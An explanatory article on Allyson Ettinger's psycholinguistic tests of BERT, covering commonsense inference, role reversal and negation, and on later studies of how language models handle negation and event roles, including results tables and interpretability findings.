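# Allyson Ettinger's influence on psycholinguistic testing of language models

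## How Ettinger turned human brain experiments into tests for BERT

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people produce and understand language. Since about 2016, researchers have borrowed its methods to examine language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Typically, a researcher gives the model a sentence with one feature tightly controlled and looks at the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Allyson Ettinger used three sets of sentences from experiments on the human brain to test BERT, then a very popular language model. Each set served as a diagnostic, a small, controlled test that targets one kind of information. The journal version appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2020, and other researchers have since run the same sentences on newer models.

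Ettinger began by studying how people process language. After degrees in linguistics and psychology at Brandeis University, Ettinger spent two years at New York University studying language with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Ettinger then completed a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2018 under Colin Phillips and Philip Resnik, researching computer models of the brain's responses to sentences. Ettinger next spent a year at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and four years on the linguistics and computer science faculty of the University of Chicago. According to Ettinger's web page, where the newest entry dates from November 2025, Ettinger is now a senior research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on the team that pre-trains its open OLMo models. Ettinger works on training data there, with a recent focus on "midtraining",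 a shorter stage of training on specialized text that follows the main one. Ettinger was a core contributor to the models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

### BERT and two measures of human expectation

In 2018, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, a masked language model trained mainly to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. Autoregressive language models, such as those in the GPT series, use only the preceding words. BERT came in two sizes, BERT-base with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and BERT-large with 340 million. Developers normally trained it further on a specific task before using it. Ettinger skipped that step and tested BERT as it was after pre-training, because pre-training seemed to be what made the model so adaptable.

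Psychologists have more than one way to measure how strongly people expect a word, and Ettinger's method depends on cases where two of these measures give different results.

To measure cloze probability, an experimenter shows people an unfinished sentence and asks them to fill in the missing word. If 74 people out of 100 write *lipstick*, the cloze probability of *lipstick* in that context is .74. Participants usually have no time limit, so they can use all the information in the sentence. Ettinger therefore treats cloze as the best available standard for what a predictor should expect.

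The other is the N400, an electrical response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a person encounters a word. The less expected the word, the larger the response. The N400 is often consistent with cloze, and Stefan Frank and colleagues showed in 2013 that a language model's probabilities can predict the size of the response. But because the response comes so soon after the word, it sometimes shows no trace of information that people readily use when they have time to think.

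### Choosing the sentences

Ettinger selected experiments in which the N400 was insensitive to a distinction that people make when they give untimed cloze answers or judge whether a sentence is true.

The sentences in CPRAG-102, the set on commonsense and pragmatic inference, come from Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas (1999). In their experiment, the N400 showed some expectation for a wrong word if it belonged to the same category as the right one, although people almost never give that word in a cloze test. ROLE-88 uses sentences from Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues (2016), including Ettinger's doctoral advisor, Phillips. They reversed who does what to whom, as in *which customer the waitress had served* and *which waitress the customer had served*. The reversal changes people's cloze answers considerably, but the N400 to *served* was similar in both orders.

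For NEG-136 Ettinger went back to Ira Fischler and colleagues (1983), who had compared sentences like *A robin is a bird* and *A robin is not a bird*. The N400 continued to favor *bird* after *not*, where it makes the sentence false. Since almost anything can follow *A robin is not a*, cloze is of little use here, and Ettinger scores these items by truth. A supplement to the set comes from Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg (2008), who wrote affirmative and negative sentences that differ in how natural they are to say. (The first preprint, of July 2019, calls two of the sets CPRAG-34 and NEG-88. The figure of 102 comes from pairing each of 34 contexts with three possible endings.)

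The reason for this choice is that the N400 reflects a quick prediction, and a model might miss the same information that a quick prediction can miss. The model won't necessarily fail on the same items, however. BERT usually told the role reversals apart, but it ignored *not* in the simple sentences. Still, the rule selects items that a predictor can get right only by using a particular piece of information, and there is already evidence that some kind of predictor can fail to use it.

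Ettinger's aim is to find out what information a model can use when it assigns probabilities to words in context. She writes that "we are not testing whether LMs are psycholinguistically plausible". She uses the N400 to select the sentences but scores the model against cloze answers or truth, so a model whose probabilities faithfully reproduced the N400 would do badly on these tests.

By 2019, researchers were already testing neural networks with controlled sentences. Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg had used them in 2016 to study whether the networks learn syntactic dependencies, and Goldberg had already given BERT several similar tests, on which it did very well. Most of this earlier work concerned grammar. Ettinger extended it to common sense, typical events, category membership and negation. She examined which words BERT produced as well as which of two candidates it rated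 more likely.

### From a sentence to a score

BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and breaks rarer words into pieces, so it can fill a single blank only with a word that has its own entry. Ettinger first removed contexts whose expected word had no entry. This left 34 of the 40 contexts that Federmeier and Kutas had made available and 88 of the 120 sentences from Chow and colleagues. Both sets are very small for machine learning, though ordinary for a laboratory experiment.

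The word to predict comes last in every item, so all the relevant information is on its left and the tests suit autoregressive models as well as BERT. Ettinger began each input with BERT's usual start marker and replaced the final word with its marker for a hidden word, followed by a full stop and an end marker. To help BERT, Ettinger included the full stop, which indicates that a single word completes the sentence. Without it, the model might predict the beginning of a longer phrase.

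BERT responds with a raw score for each entry in its vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the score of word $w$, then

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. Ettinger sometimes sets these values beside cloze probabilities, with the warning that the comparison is loose, because the share of people who choose a word is a different quantity from a probability over a vocabulary.

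Ettinger measures the model's predictions in two ways. Top-k accuracy is the share of contexts in which the expected word is among the model's k most probable predictions, and Ettinger reports it for k = 1 and k = 5. Completion sensitivity is the share of items in which the model gives the good completion a higher probability than the bad one. A model can succeed on the second measure and fail on the first if, for example, it ranks the good completion fortieth and the bad one four-hundredth. Ettinger also examines the model's top predictions, which often show which part of the context the model relied on.

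### CPRAG-102: lipstick and snow

One item in CPRAG-102 is about a man who complains that he could not get the red color off his face after a woman kissed him. In the second sentence, he asks her "to stop wearing that ____". The expected word is *lipstick*. The two inappropriate endings are *mascara*, which is also makeup, and *bracelet*, which is not.

Predicting *lipstick* takes two inferences: a common-sense one that a red mark from a kiss suggests lipstick, and a pragmatic one that the man wants her to stop wearing the thing he was complaining about. The second sentence alone would fit any garment or piece of jewelry, and the expected word never occurs earlier in the item, so the model cannot copy it. People find the items easy, with an average cloze probability of .74 for the expected word, against .004 for the wrong word from the same category and .001 for the wrong word from another.

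BERT-base's top prediction was the expected word in 23.5% of the 34 contexts, and BERT-large's was in 35.3%. For both models, the expected word was among the top five predictions in 18 contexts (52.9%).

Some items contain a word that nearly gives the answer away, such as *touchdown* for *football* or *checkmate* for *chess*. To see how much such cues could help BERT, Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, which destroys its message but keeps its vocabulary, and averaged the results over 100 shuffles. Top-5 accuracy fell to 36.1% for BERT-base and 39.2% for BERT-large. Cutting the second sentence down to the two words before the blank had a similar effect (35.3% and 32.4%). With both changes at once, accuracy was still 22.1% and 21.3%. So BERT does use word order and the more distant parts of the context, but it gets about seven of the 34 contexts right without them, and those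 successes can hardly count as evidence of pragmatic reasoning.

The failures are more revealing. In two items, BERT-large completed the second sentence sensibly but made no visible use of the situation in the first. In one, snow has piled up on the drive and the family cannot get the car out. Albert wakes up, and his father hands him a ____. A human reader thinks of a shovel, but BERT-large's five most probable words were *note*, *letter*, *gun*, *blanket* and *newspaper*. In the other, a man needs to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from a neighbor. BERT-large proposed a car, a house, a room, a truck and an apartment.

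BERT looks better on completion sensitivity. The base model gave the expected word a higher probability than both wrong words in 73.5% of items, and the large model did so in 79.4%, compared with about 33% for random choice. But many of the margins were tiny, and when Ettinger required the expected word to lead by more than .01, the figures dropped to 44.1% and 58.8%. Ettinger considers this threshold very generous, because the gap in human cloze values averages about .74, and concludes that BERT is much less sensitive to the distinction than people are.

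That conclusion is probably right, but the threshold is crude. It applies to the absolute difference between two probabilities, and BERT spreads its probability over 30,000 vocabulary entries. A model that gave *lipstick* .009 and *mascara* .0001 would fail the item despite rating the right word ninety times as probable. The drop therefore reflects both a weak preference between the words and low confidence in either.

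### The same sentences on other models

Ettinger released the test files and code, and Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, used the files to compare 17 models from six families. They reproduced Ettinger's figures for BERT and then obtained these results on the CPRAG set, which one of their tables labels CPRAG-126:

| Model | How it divides text into vocabulary entries | Expected word in top five | Expected word preferred to the wrong ones |
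|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | WordPiece | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| BERT-large | WordPiece | 52.9% | 79.4% |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | WordPiece | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| RoBERTa-large (a BERT-like model with ten times the training text) | BPE | 82.4% | 29.4% |
| ALBERT v2 xxlarge (a BERT variant that reuses parameters across layers) | SentencePiece | 85.3% | 32.4% |
| T5-xl (a model that generates the missing text) | SentencePiece | 58.8% | 14.7% |

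Some of the newer models are far ahead of BERT on top-5 accuracy but appear to be far behind it on preference, and the two results are hard to reconcile. RoBERTa-large had the expected word among its top five in 28 of 34 contexts but preferred it to the wrong words in only 10. If both figures are right, a wrong word such as *mascara* ranked above the right one within the top five in at least 18 contexts. It seems unlikely that a model good enough to find *lipstick* among 50,000 entries would make this mistake so often.

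A scoring error is a more plausible explanation. Every model in the comparison that uses BERT's WordPiece scheme scores above 70% on preference, while no other model, including every version of the autoregressive GPT-2, exceeds 32.4%. Ettinger chose words that are single entries in BERT's vocabulary. Other schemes may split those words or store them in a different form, and a simple lookup would then return the wrong probability. This is a conjecture, but until someone rules it out, the preference figures for the other families deserve little weight. The top-5 figures do not have this problem.

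Lialin and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters does not correlate with performance within a model family, but they tested this statistically on a different benchmark, oLMpics. On CPRAG, top-5 accuracy rises with every increase in size within RoBERTa, T5 and both versions of ALBERT, though BERT's two sizes tie. Size is a poor guide across families, since the largest ALBERT does much better than BERT-large with fewer parameters (235 million).

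They also found that removing Ettinger's full stop cut BERT's accuracy on CPRAG from 52.9% to 3%. When nothing follows the blank, a model presumably tends to predict the punctuation mark itself. The result supports Ettinger's decision to include the full stop, but it also shows that a low score may be due more to a test's format than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

A prediction that differs from the answer key is not always wrong. After the sentence in which Rosaline announces "Checkmate", many models predicted that she was getting really good at *this* or *it*, while the answer key has *chess*. Lialin and colleagues judged 79.4% of T5-xl's predictions to be plausible in both meaning and grammar, although the model's top-5 accuracy was only 58.8%. In another item, which only one of the paper's authors could complete, a child claims to be an animal like Eeyore, and the expected word is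 *donkey*.

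## Negation tests from BERT to the models of 2026

The best-known result in Ettinger's paper comes from the NEG-136 test. The simple part of NEG-136 has 72 items, built from 18 nouns and nine categories that Fischler and colleagues had used. Each noun appears in an affirmative and a negative sentence, and each sentence has two possible endings. For example, "A robin is a" can end in *bird* or *tree*, and adding *not* makes *tree* the true ending.

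Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negative ones. BERT could evidently match nouns to their categories. In the affirmative sentences, the correct category was always among its top five predictions, and when it wasn't first, the model had repeated the subject, as in *A daisy is a daisy*. But adding *not* changed the predictions little. BERT-large's top predictions were *bird*, *robin*, *person*, *hunter* and *pigeon* after *A robin is a*, and *robin*, *bird*, *penguin*, *man* and *fly* after *A robin is not a*.

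BERT did use other small words. After *A hammer is an*, its top five predictions all began with a vowel (*object*, *instrument*, *axe*, *implement*, *explosive*). The word *an* sharply limits what can come next, unlike *not*, which rules out almost nothing.

The supplementary sentences from Nieuwland and Kuperberg complicate the result. On negative sentences that people might naturally say, such as *Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy*, BERT-base preferred the true ending in 87.5% of cases and BERT-large in 100%. On less natural ones, such as *Vitamins and proteins are not very bad*, both scored 0% again. The samples are tiny, with only 16 base contexts in total. The percentages fit a split into eight natural and eight less natural contexts, so 87.5% would be seven sentences out of eight.

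Ettinger thinks the difference more likely arose because statements like the natural ones are more frequent in BERT's training text than because of naturalness itself. She did not count them, so this is a conjecture, though a plausible one. BERT-base did better on the natural sentences with a negation than on those without (87.5% against 62.5%), as it might if it had learned common phrases without a general grasp of *not*.

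Negation is common in the two kinds of text on which Google trained BERT. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, cite counts that put it in over 28% of sentences in books and about 9% of those in Wikipedia. But if Ettinger is right, this text contained few negated statements with predictable endings. Because *not* often helps very little in predicting words, a model that learns by predicting them will rely more on other cues.

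Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reached much the same result in parallel. Their paper, subtitled "Birds can talk, but cannot fly", appeared in 2020 and reports tests they ran in 2019 on BERT and two other models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't*, the models behaved as if words like *not* were invisible. Kassner started from factual knowledge rather than brain experiments, reasoning that a model that has learned that a bird can fly should also treat "a bird cannot fly" as false. Their agreement with Ettinger makes it unlikely that her result was due to Fischler's choice of nouns.

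### Larger models and the same word

For several years, making models larger did not solve the problem. In 2023, Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), larger models were no better at negation and were sometimes worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Only instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the problem. Also in 2023, Iker García-Ferrero and colleagues released a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences. They found that models relied on superficial cues, and that extra training on negation helped but did not fully solve the problem.

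Later work suggests that saying models "ignore" *not* is too strong, at least for newer models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as *An animal that is not an amphibian is a* and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. The models chose correctly in 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, which is about chance. Yet in 95–98% of the pairs, adding *not* shifted the probabilities toward the correct answer, though often not far enough to make it the more probable one.

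Ettinger's completion sensitivity measure cannot detect this kind of shift because it records only which ending is more probable. A model could score 0% even if adding *not* narrowed the probability gap between *bird* and *tree* every time.

Zhou and colleagues trace the wrong answers to attention modules in the later layers, which carry information from one part of the input to another. These modules promote words associated with the negated concept, counteracting earlier processing that had handled *not* correctly. When the researchers disabled them, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%, still leaving about a third of the answers wrong.

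### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues published a much larger test that included two commercial models. They took questions from six existing benchmarks. Two cover general facts, two require reasoning over facts, and two have questions about images. A program located the part of each question that asks for the answer, inserted *not*, *n't*, *never* or *by no means* there, and changed nothing else. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?"

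An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then removed pairs in which the negated question was ungrammatical, ambiguous or no longer a plain denial of the original. Of the 126,756 pairs, 105,048 remained. Most of the rejected questions used *never*, which adds a meaning about time.

A model answers the two versions separately, and a pair counts only if the original answer is correct. The test is lenient, since any city except Madrid would do for the question about Spain. Yoon and colleagues report how often the answer changed. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the share of cases in which the model repeated itself:

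| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct (Ai2) | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 54.3% | 39.7% |

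GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the remaining cases, they repeated it. OLMo 3, from the family of models that Ettinger helped to build, falls in the middle of the group. When models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Larger models did better within the Gemma 3 family, where the rate of changed answers rose from 39.1% to 47.4% and then 62.6%. The largest Gemma did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5, though small differences in this table mean little. Each model was tested only on the pairs whose original question it had answered correctly, so no two models had quite the same test. The Llama and OLMo averages also leave out the image questions.

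GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the models tested, which is not ideal. Three of the researchers checked a sample of answers, and the model's decisions about repetition matched their majority 98% of the time, but the sample contained only answers from Gemma 3 12B.

More important, Yoon and colleagues do not say, even in their appendices, whether the models could reason in writing before answering. They also did not test the strongest models of late 2026. Their figures therefore show that recent commercial models can fail on these questions, but not how often the best available model would fail if it could reason in writing first.

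The wording of a negated question can also matter a great deal. Hasan and colleagues asked models about simple inferences, with written reasoning turned off wherever possible. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78.1% of the time when a question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 20.8% of the time when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". The researchers suspect that the second form is ambiguous, because English speakers often use it to invite agreement. They are probably right, since a model that was merely confused would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, and a score of 20.8% suggests that the model often took the question in the opposite sense. Similarly, a model might assume that an odd question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a mistake and answer "What is the capital of Spain?" instead.

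### Suppressing Madrid and promoting Paris

Yoon and colleagues also studied the internal activity of four of the open models, concentrating on Gemma 3 12B. They compared the model's activity on the two versions of a question, then swapped parts of the activity from one version into the other to see which changed the answer.

For the ordinary question, certain attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) use the word *Spain* to raise the probability of *Madrid*. When the question contains *not*, they use *Spain* much less. Other heads give more weight to *the capital of*, which helps keep the answer a city. A small set of neurons then promotes a particular city, such as *Paris*. These neurons tend to promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was.

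This arrangement works well for Spain, but it would work badly for France if the model's most common alternative is *Paris*, the answer to avoid. The test results fit this account. Models repeated their original answer more when it was also their most frequent answer to negated questions. This held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, they also repeated the original answer more when they were more confident of it. A system that used its knowledge of the capital to decide what to exclude should repeat it less when more confident.

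The researchers contrast this with accounts of human negation, such as the one by Fischler and colleagues, in which a person first understands the affirmative content and then uses it to work out what to reject.

The reason the process fails is less clear. In successful cases, the share of attention that one important head gave to the words identifying the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% under negation. In failures it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%, so the suppression was weaker. When the researchers artificially strengthened both the suppression and the promotion in a set of cases where Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer, the model still gave the original answer in 57.6% of them. They also checked whether the selected heads supported the original answer more in failures than in successes, which would have explained why confident answers are hard to change. They found no sign of this extra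 support in any of the four models.

### Perfect scores on formal rules

One month earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 had scored perfectly on a different negation test. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" and asked whether another proposition was true. The difficulty comes from loops in the rules. Suppose e is true if f is not, and f is true if e is not. There are then two consistent solutions, one with e true and one with f true.

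Whether e counts as true then depends on the meaning of *not*, which logicians have defined in several ways. On a "credulous" reading, e is true because it is true in at least one solution. On a "skeptical" reading, it is not, because it isn't true in all of them. The "well-founded" reading leaves e undefined. A fourth reading follows the procedure of the programming language Prolog, which would repeat this loop forever. Each prompt specified one reading, and logic software supplied the correct answer.

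The main test had 480 prompts, made by giving each of 120 sets of rules under four readings. Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both answered every prompt correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect except on the well-founded reading, where it scored 81%. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading.

The perfect scores don't look like luck. When Bao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol still answered all 640 prompts correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 99.7% correctly. An automated check of the models' written reasoning could assess 219 of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 262 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it found no wrong verdict on the key propositions in any of them.

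These results deserve as much weight as those of Yoon and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 took both tests, so its repeated answers in one of them cannot mean that it is generally unable to apply *not*. But the tests differ in several ways. In the formal test, the model wrote out its working, the prompt specified how to treat negation, and the invented proposition q had no famous answer like *Madrid* that could interfere.

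Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning matters. When Bao and colleagues told the three open-weight models to determine the truth value of every proposition before answering, the models' accuracy on another set of rules rose from 59% to 82%, from 62% to 69% and from 49% to 62%. But the prompt also explained how to handle loops, so the gain may not come from the written reasoning alone. A more direct test would be to ask one model the questions about capitals with written reasoning switched on and then off.

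The formal test uses artificial rules, and the frontier models were tested at only one level of complexity, so a perfect score does not guarantee that a model will handle negation in everyday sentences.

### Ettinger's remarks to Quanta

Ettinger discussed the problem in the 2023 Quanta Magazine article. By then ChatGPT and Google's Bard could answer the CPRAG-102 item that BERT had got wrong, working out that Albert's father had handed him a shovel. But they still had trouble with "What animals don't have paws or lay eggs, but have wings?" Bard replied that there were none. ChatGPT correctly named bats but added flying squirrels and flying lemurs, which have no wings.

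Ettinger said that negation failures "tended to be fairly consistent as models got larger" and that general world knowledge did not help. The first claim fairly described the evidence at the time, including the results of Truong and colleagues. It no longer holds everywhere, because the largest Gemma 3 model repeats its answers far less often than the smallest. All three Gemma models had undergone instruction tuning, which had also eased the problem in 2023. The second claim remains more accurate. In 2026, confidently knowing an answer still made models more likely to repeat it when they should have avoided it.

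Ettinger also said that "the task of prediction is not equivalent to the task of understanding", which is plainly true of the tasks themselves. Someone who fully understands *A robin is not a* might still expect *bird* before *tree*, because hardly anyone would bother to deny that a robin is a tree. But Ettinger had also suggested in the original paper that models might be unable to learn what *not* means by predicting words, and later evidence contradicts this. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two of the models that Zhou and colleagues examined, had learned only by predicting text, and *not* shifted their probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

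According to Quanta Magazine, Ettinger suspected that mastering negation would require a fundamental shift away from word prediction as the training objective. Developers have since partly made that shift. They still train models to predict text first, but then train them further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. This further training may have contributed to the perfect scores on formal rules, though Bao and colleagues did not test that, and it has not stopped models from repeating "Madrid".

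More specific training can make a model change its answers much more often. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences further when it had been more confident of the original answer. The rate of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on the benchmark used for training and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, while the model's average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary training on example answers raised the rate about as much, but the model then gave the same few answers over and over.

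Tan and Blanco obtained a smaller gain with BERT-large. They trained it to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation, and then trained it to answer questions about passages containing negation. The prediction training raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 50.1% at best. Training on negative prefixes and suffixes, as in *unable* and *careless*, helped most, and training on single words such as *not* helped least.

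## Role reversal, minimal pairs and later diagnostics

BERT handled role reversal much better than negation. In ROLE-88, the set based on Chow and colleagues' role reversals, *served* fits *which customer the waitress had ____* but not *which waitress the customer had ____*. Ettinger compares the probability of *served* in the two contexts, whereas the other two tests compare different endings to the same context. Both contexts contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give *served* the same probability in each.

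BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the appropriate order in 75.0% of items, and BERT-large did so in 86.4%. The difference was large in the item about the waitress and the customer (.37 for BERT-base and .6 for BERT-large), but most differences were tiny. When Ettinger counted only differences above .01, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. Among people, the cloze probability of a verb differs by .233 on average between the two orders.

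BERT was worse at predicting the right verb, with top-5 accuracy of 27.3% for the base model and 37.5% for the large one. These items are less predictable than those in CPRAG-102, because people agree less about the answer. But even where at least a third of people gave the same verb, that verb was among BERT-large's top five predictions only 52.9% of the time.

Ettinger attributes the errors to weak knowledge of events, or of what the roles imply, rather than insensitivity to word order. In the waitress pair, for example, both models ranked *served* first in both orders. Its probability fell sharply when the nouns changed places, so the models did register the swap, but they did not find a better verb for something a customer does to a waitress. A human reader might think of *tipped*, but BERT-large's next four predictions were *chosen*, *called*, *ordered* and *been*.

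BERT-large made more use than BERT-base of how the two nouns fit together. When Ettinger replaced one of them with a vague word (*one* or *other*), BERT-large's top-5 accuracy dropped from 37.5% to about 20%, while BERT-base's fell by less than five points. BERT-base also predicted that a girl had *killed* or *bitten* a bear, which BERT-large did not.

### The same sentences, scored by surprisal

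Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, returned to the sentences from Chow and colleagues. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context:

$$S(w, c) = -\log_2 P(w \mid c).$$

For each item they subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible context $c_p$ from its surprisal in the implausible context $c_i$:

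$$S(\text{verb}, c_i) - S(\text{verb}, c_p) = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{verb} \mid c_p)}{P(\text{verb} \mid c_i)}.$$

A positive result means that the model assigned the verb a higher probability where it belongs. The measure depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it avoids the main weakness of Ettinger's .01 threshold. A ninetyfold drop in probability scores about 6.5 bits, which is a large effect, even when both probabilities are very small.

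Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of change, for which earlier experiments had recorded the N400:

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible | Difference in people's N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-arguments (120 items) | *which customer the waitress served* | *which waitress the customer served* | Little or none |
| Change-verb (96 items) | *The hearty meal was devoured* | *The hearty meal was devouring* | Little or none |
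| Replace-argument (120 items) | *which illustrator the author had hired* | *which readers the author had hired* | Clear |

The change-verb sentences come from Albert Kim and Lee Osterhout (2005). In people, then, the early response is sensitive to a noun that doesn't fit but not to a role reversal, however the experimenter produces it.

None of the seven models, all versions of GPT-2, BERT or RoBERTa, showed this pattern. Like people, they reacted more to a replaced noun than to swapped ones. But they reacted most strongly by far to the change from *devoured* to *devouring*, which barely affects people's N400. GPT-2 small came closest to the N400, since it was insensitive to the swap but quite sensitive to the replaced noun. The larger models were better at distinguishing plausible from implausible verbs, and so behaved more like people who have had time to think. GPT-2 small, the closest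 match to the brain response, was also the worst at the task, as Ettinger's choice of scoring would lead one to expect.

Lee and colleagues infer that people apply one general notion of roles to both kinds of reversal, while models rely on cues from particular words. *Devoured* and *devouring*, for example, may be unrelated entries in a model's vocabulary. This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because a meal cannot devour anything, whereas a customer could serve a waitress. The models' results may reflect the difference between an impossible event and an odd one, or just the different words at the ends of the two sentences.

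The researchers also examined the models' internals to check whether the roles of waitress and customer had been mixed up. In GPT-2 small, the attention head that linked the verb most strongly to its subject gave the subject .53 of its attention and the object less than .20, in both word orders. They conclude that the model identifies the roles correctly but uses them poorly when evaluating the verb, which is close to Ettinger's explanation. The evidence is thin because they chose the head for its attention to the subject, and the subject in these sentences is always the noun nearer the verb, so a head that attended to the nearest noun would give the same result.

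### Impossible and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) was a larger study of role reversal that separated impossible events from unlikely ones. The researchers swapped the nouns in simple sentences and compared the probability of each whole sentence with that of its reversal. *The laptop bought the teacher* is impossible, while *The boy tutored the nanny* is only unlikely. The table gives the share of pairs in which the plausible sentence scored higher. For people, a sentence's score is its average plausibility rating.

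| | Possible against impossible (128 pairs) | Likely against unlikely (129 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT-30B | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98% | 78% |
| BERT-large | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 74% |

The human score of 100% partly reflects selection, because Kauf and colleagues kept only the participants who had rated the possible events clearly higher than the impossible ones. That filter did not apply to the unlikely events, where people still did much better than any model. The models also faced a finer distinction in those pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two sentences differed by .38 on average, compared with .78 for the impossible events.

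In a further test of seven autoregressive models, accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size, but even the largest, MPT-30B, was still less accurate than people. All the ROLE-88 example pairs in Ettinger's paper involve two people or a person and an animal, so they fall on the harder side of this divide. BERT-large's 77% here is close to its 86.4% on ROLE-88, although the two studies used different sentences and measures.

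Two later papers suggest that models have learned more about unlikely events than these pairs show. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that the probabilities language models assign to descriptions of events broadly align with people's ratings of how likely the events are. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that separates probable from improbable events. A sentence's position along that direction correlates very well with how likely people judge the event to be.

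### Role reversal since 2025

No one appears to have published ROLE-88 results for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, although other researchers have built a larger set on the same pattern, ROLE-1500. The most similar recent studies use different sentences and fairly old models.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They chose events that either participant could plausibly bring about, so knowledge of typical events would not help. In all four models, the internal activity for *the lawyer saved the author* was closer to that for *the author saved the lawyer* than to that for *the author was saved by the lawyer*. People instead rated the active and passive descriptions of the same rescue as more alike.

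The models may still have tracked who saved whom. A model's internal activity has to help it predict the next word, and a sentence's form may matter more for that than for a person's rating of its meaning. In a second experiment, with 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical constructions, Denning and colleagues found little information about roles in the models' hidden units (the numbers that make up each layer's activity), but some of BERT's attention heads captured the roles regardless of construction. They could not run the attention analysis on the other three models because a word in those models can attend only to earlier words.

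*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o and other models on questions about plausible and implausible sentences, sometimes while they did a second task. With the second task, the models more often answered "No" when asked whether an implausible sentence meant what it said. This suggests that a model doing two tasks may rely on what usually happens to interpret a sentence, even when it can otherwise use the grammar to work out who did what to whom.

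### Minimal pairs and the COMPS test

The studies of role reversal all use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one controlled respect, so that a researcher can attribute a difference in probability to that change. Ettinger did not invent this method. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg had already used it in their 2016 grammar tests, for example to compare *is* and *are* after *the keys to the cabinet*. Rebecca Marvin and Linzen applied it to a wider range of grammar in 2018, and in 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs covering many parts of English grammar.

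*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) used minimal pairs to study models' knowledge of everyday things. The simplest items test whether a model assigns a higher probability to *can fly* after *A robin* than after *A penguin*. As in ROLE-88, the scored words stay the same and the context changes. This makes model families easier to compare, because each model splits *can fly* into the same tokens in both contexts. The phrase can also be any length, whereas Ettinger's original tests scored single words.

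The facts came from a study in which 123 people listed properties of everyday concepts. Such lists have large gaps. For instance, people had written *can breathe* for only 6 of 152 animals, so an uncorrected test would have penalized models for correctly attributing breathing to the other 146. Misra and colleagues used a version with these gaps filled by hand to build 49,280 pairs covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

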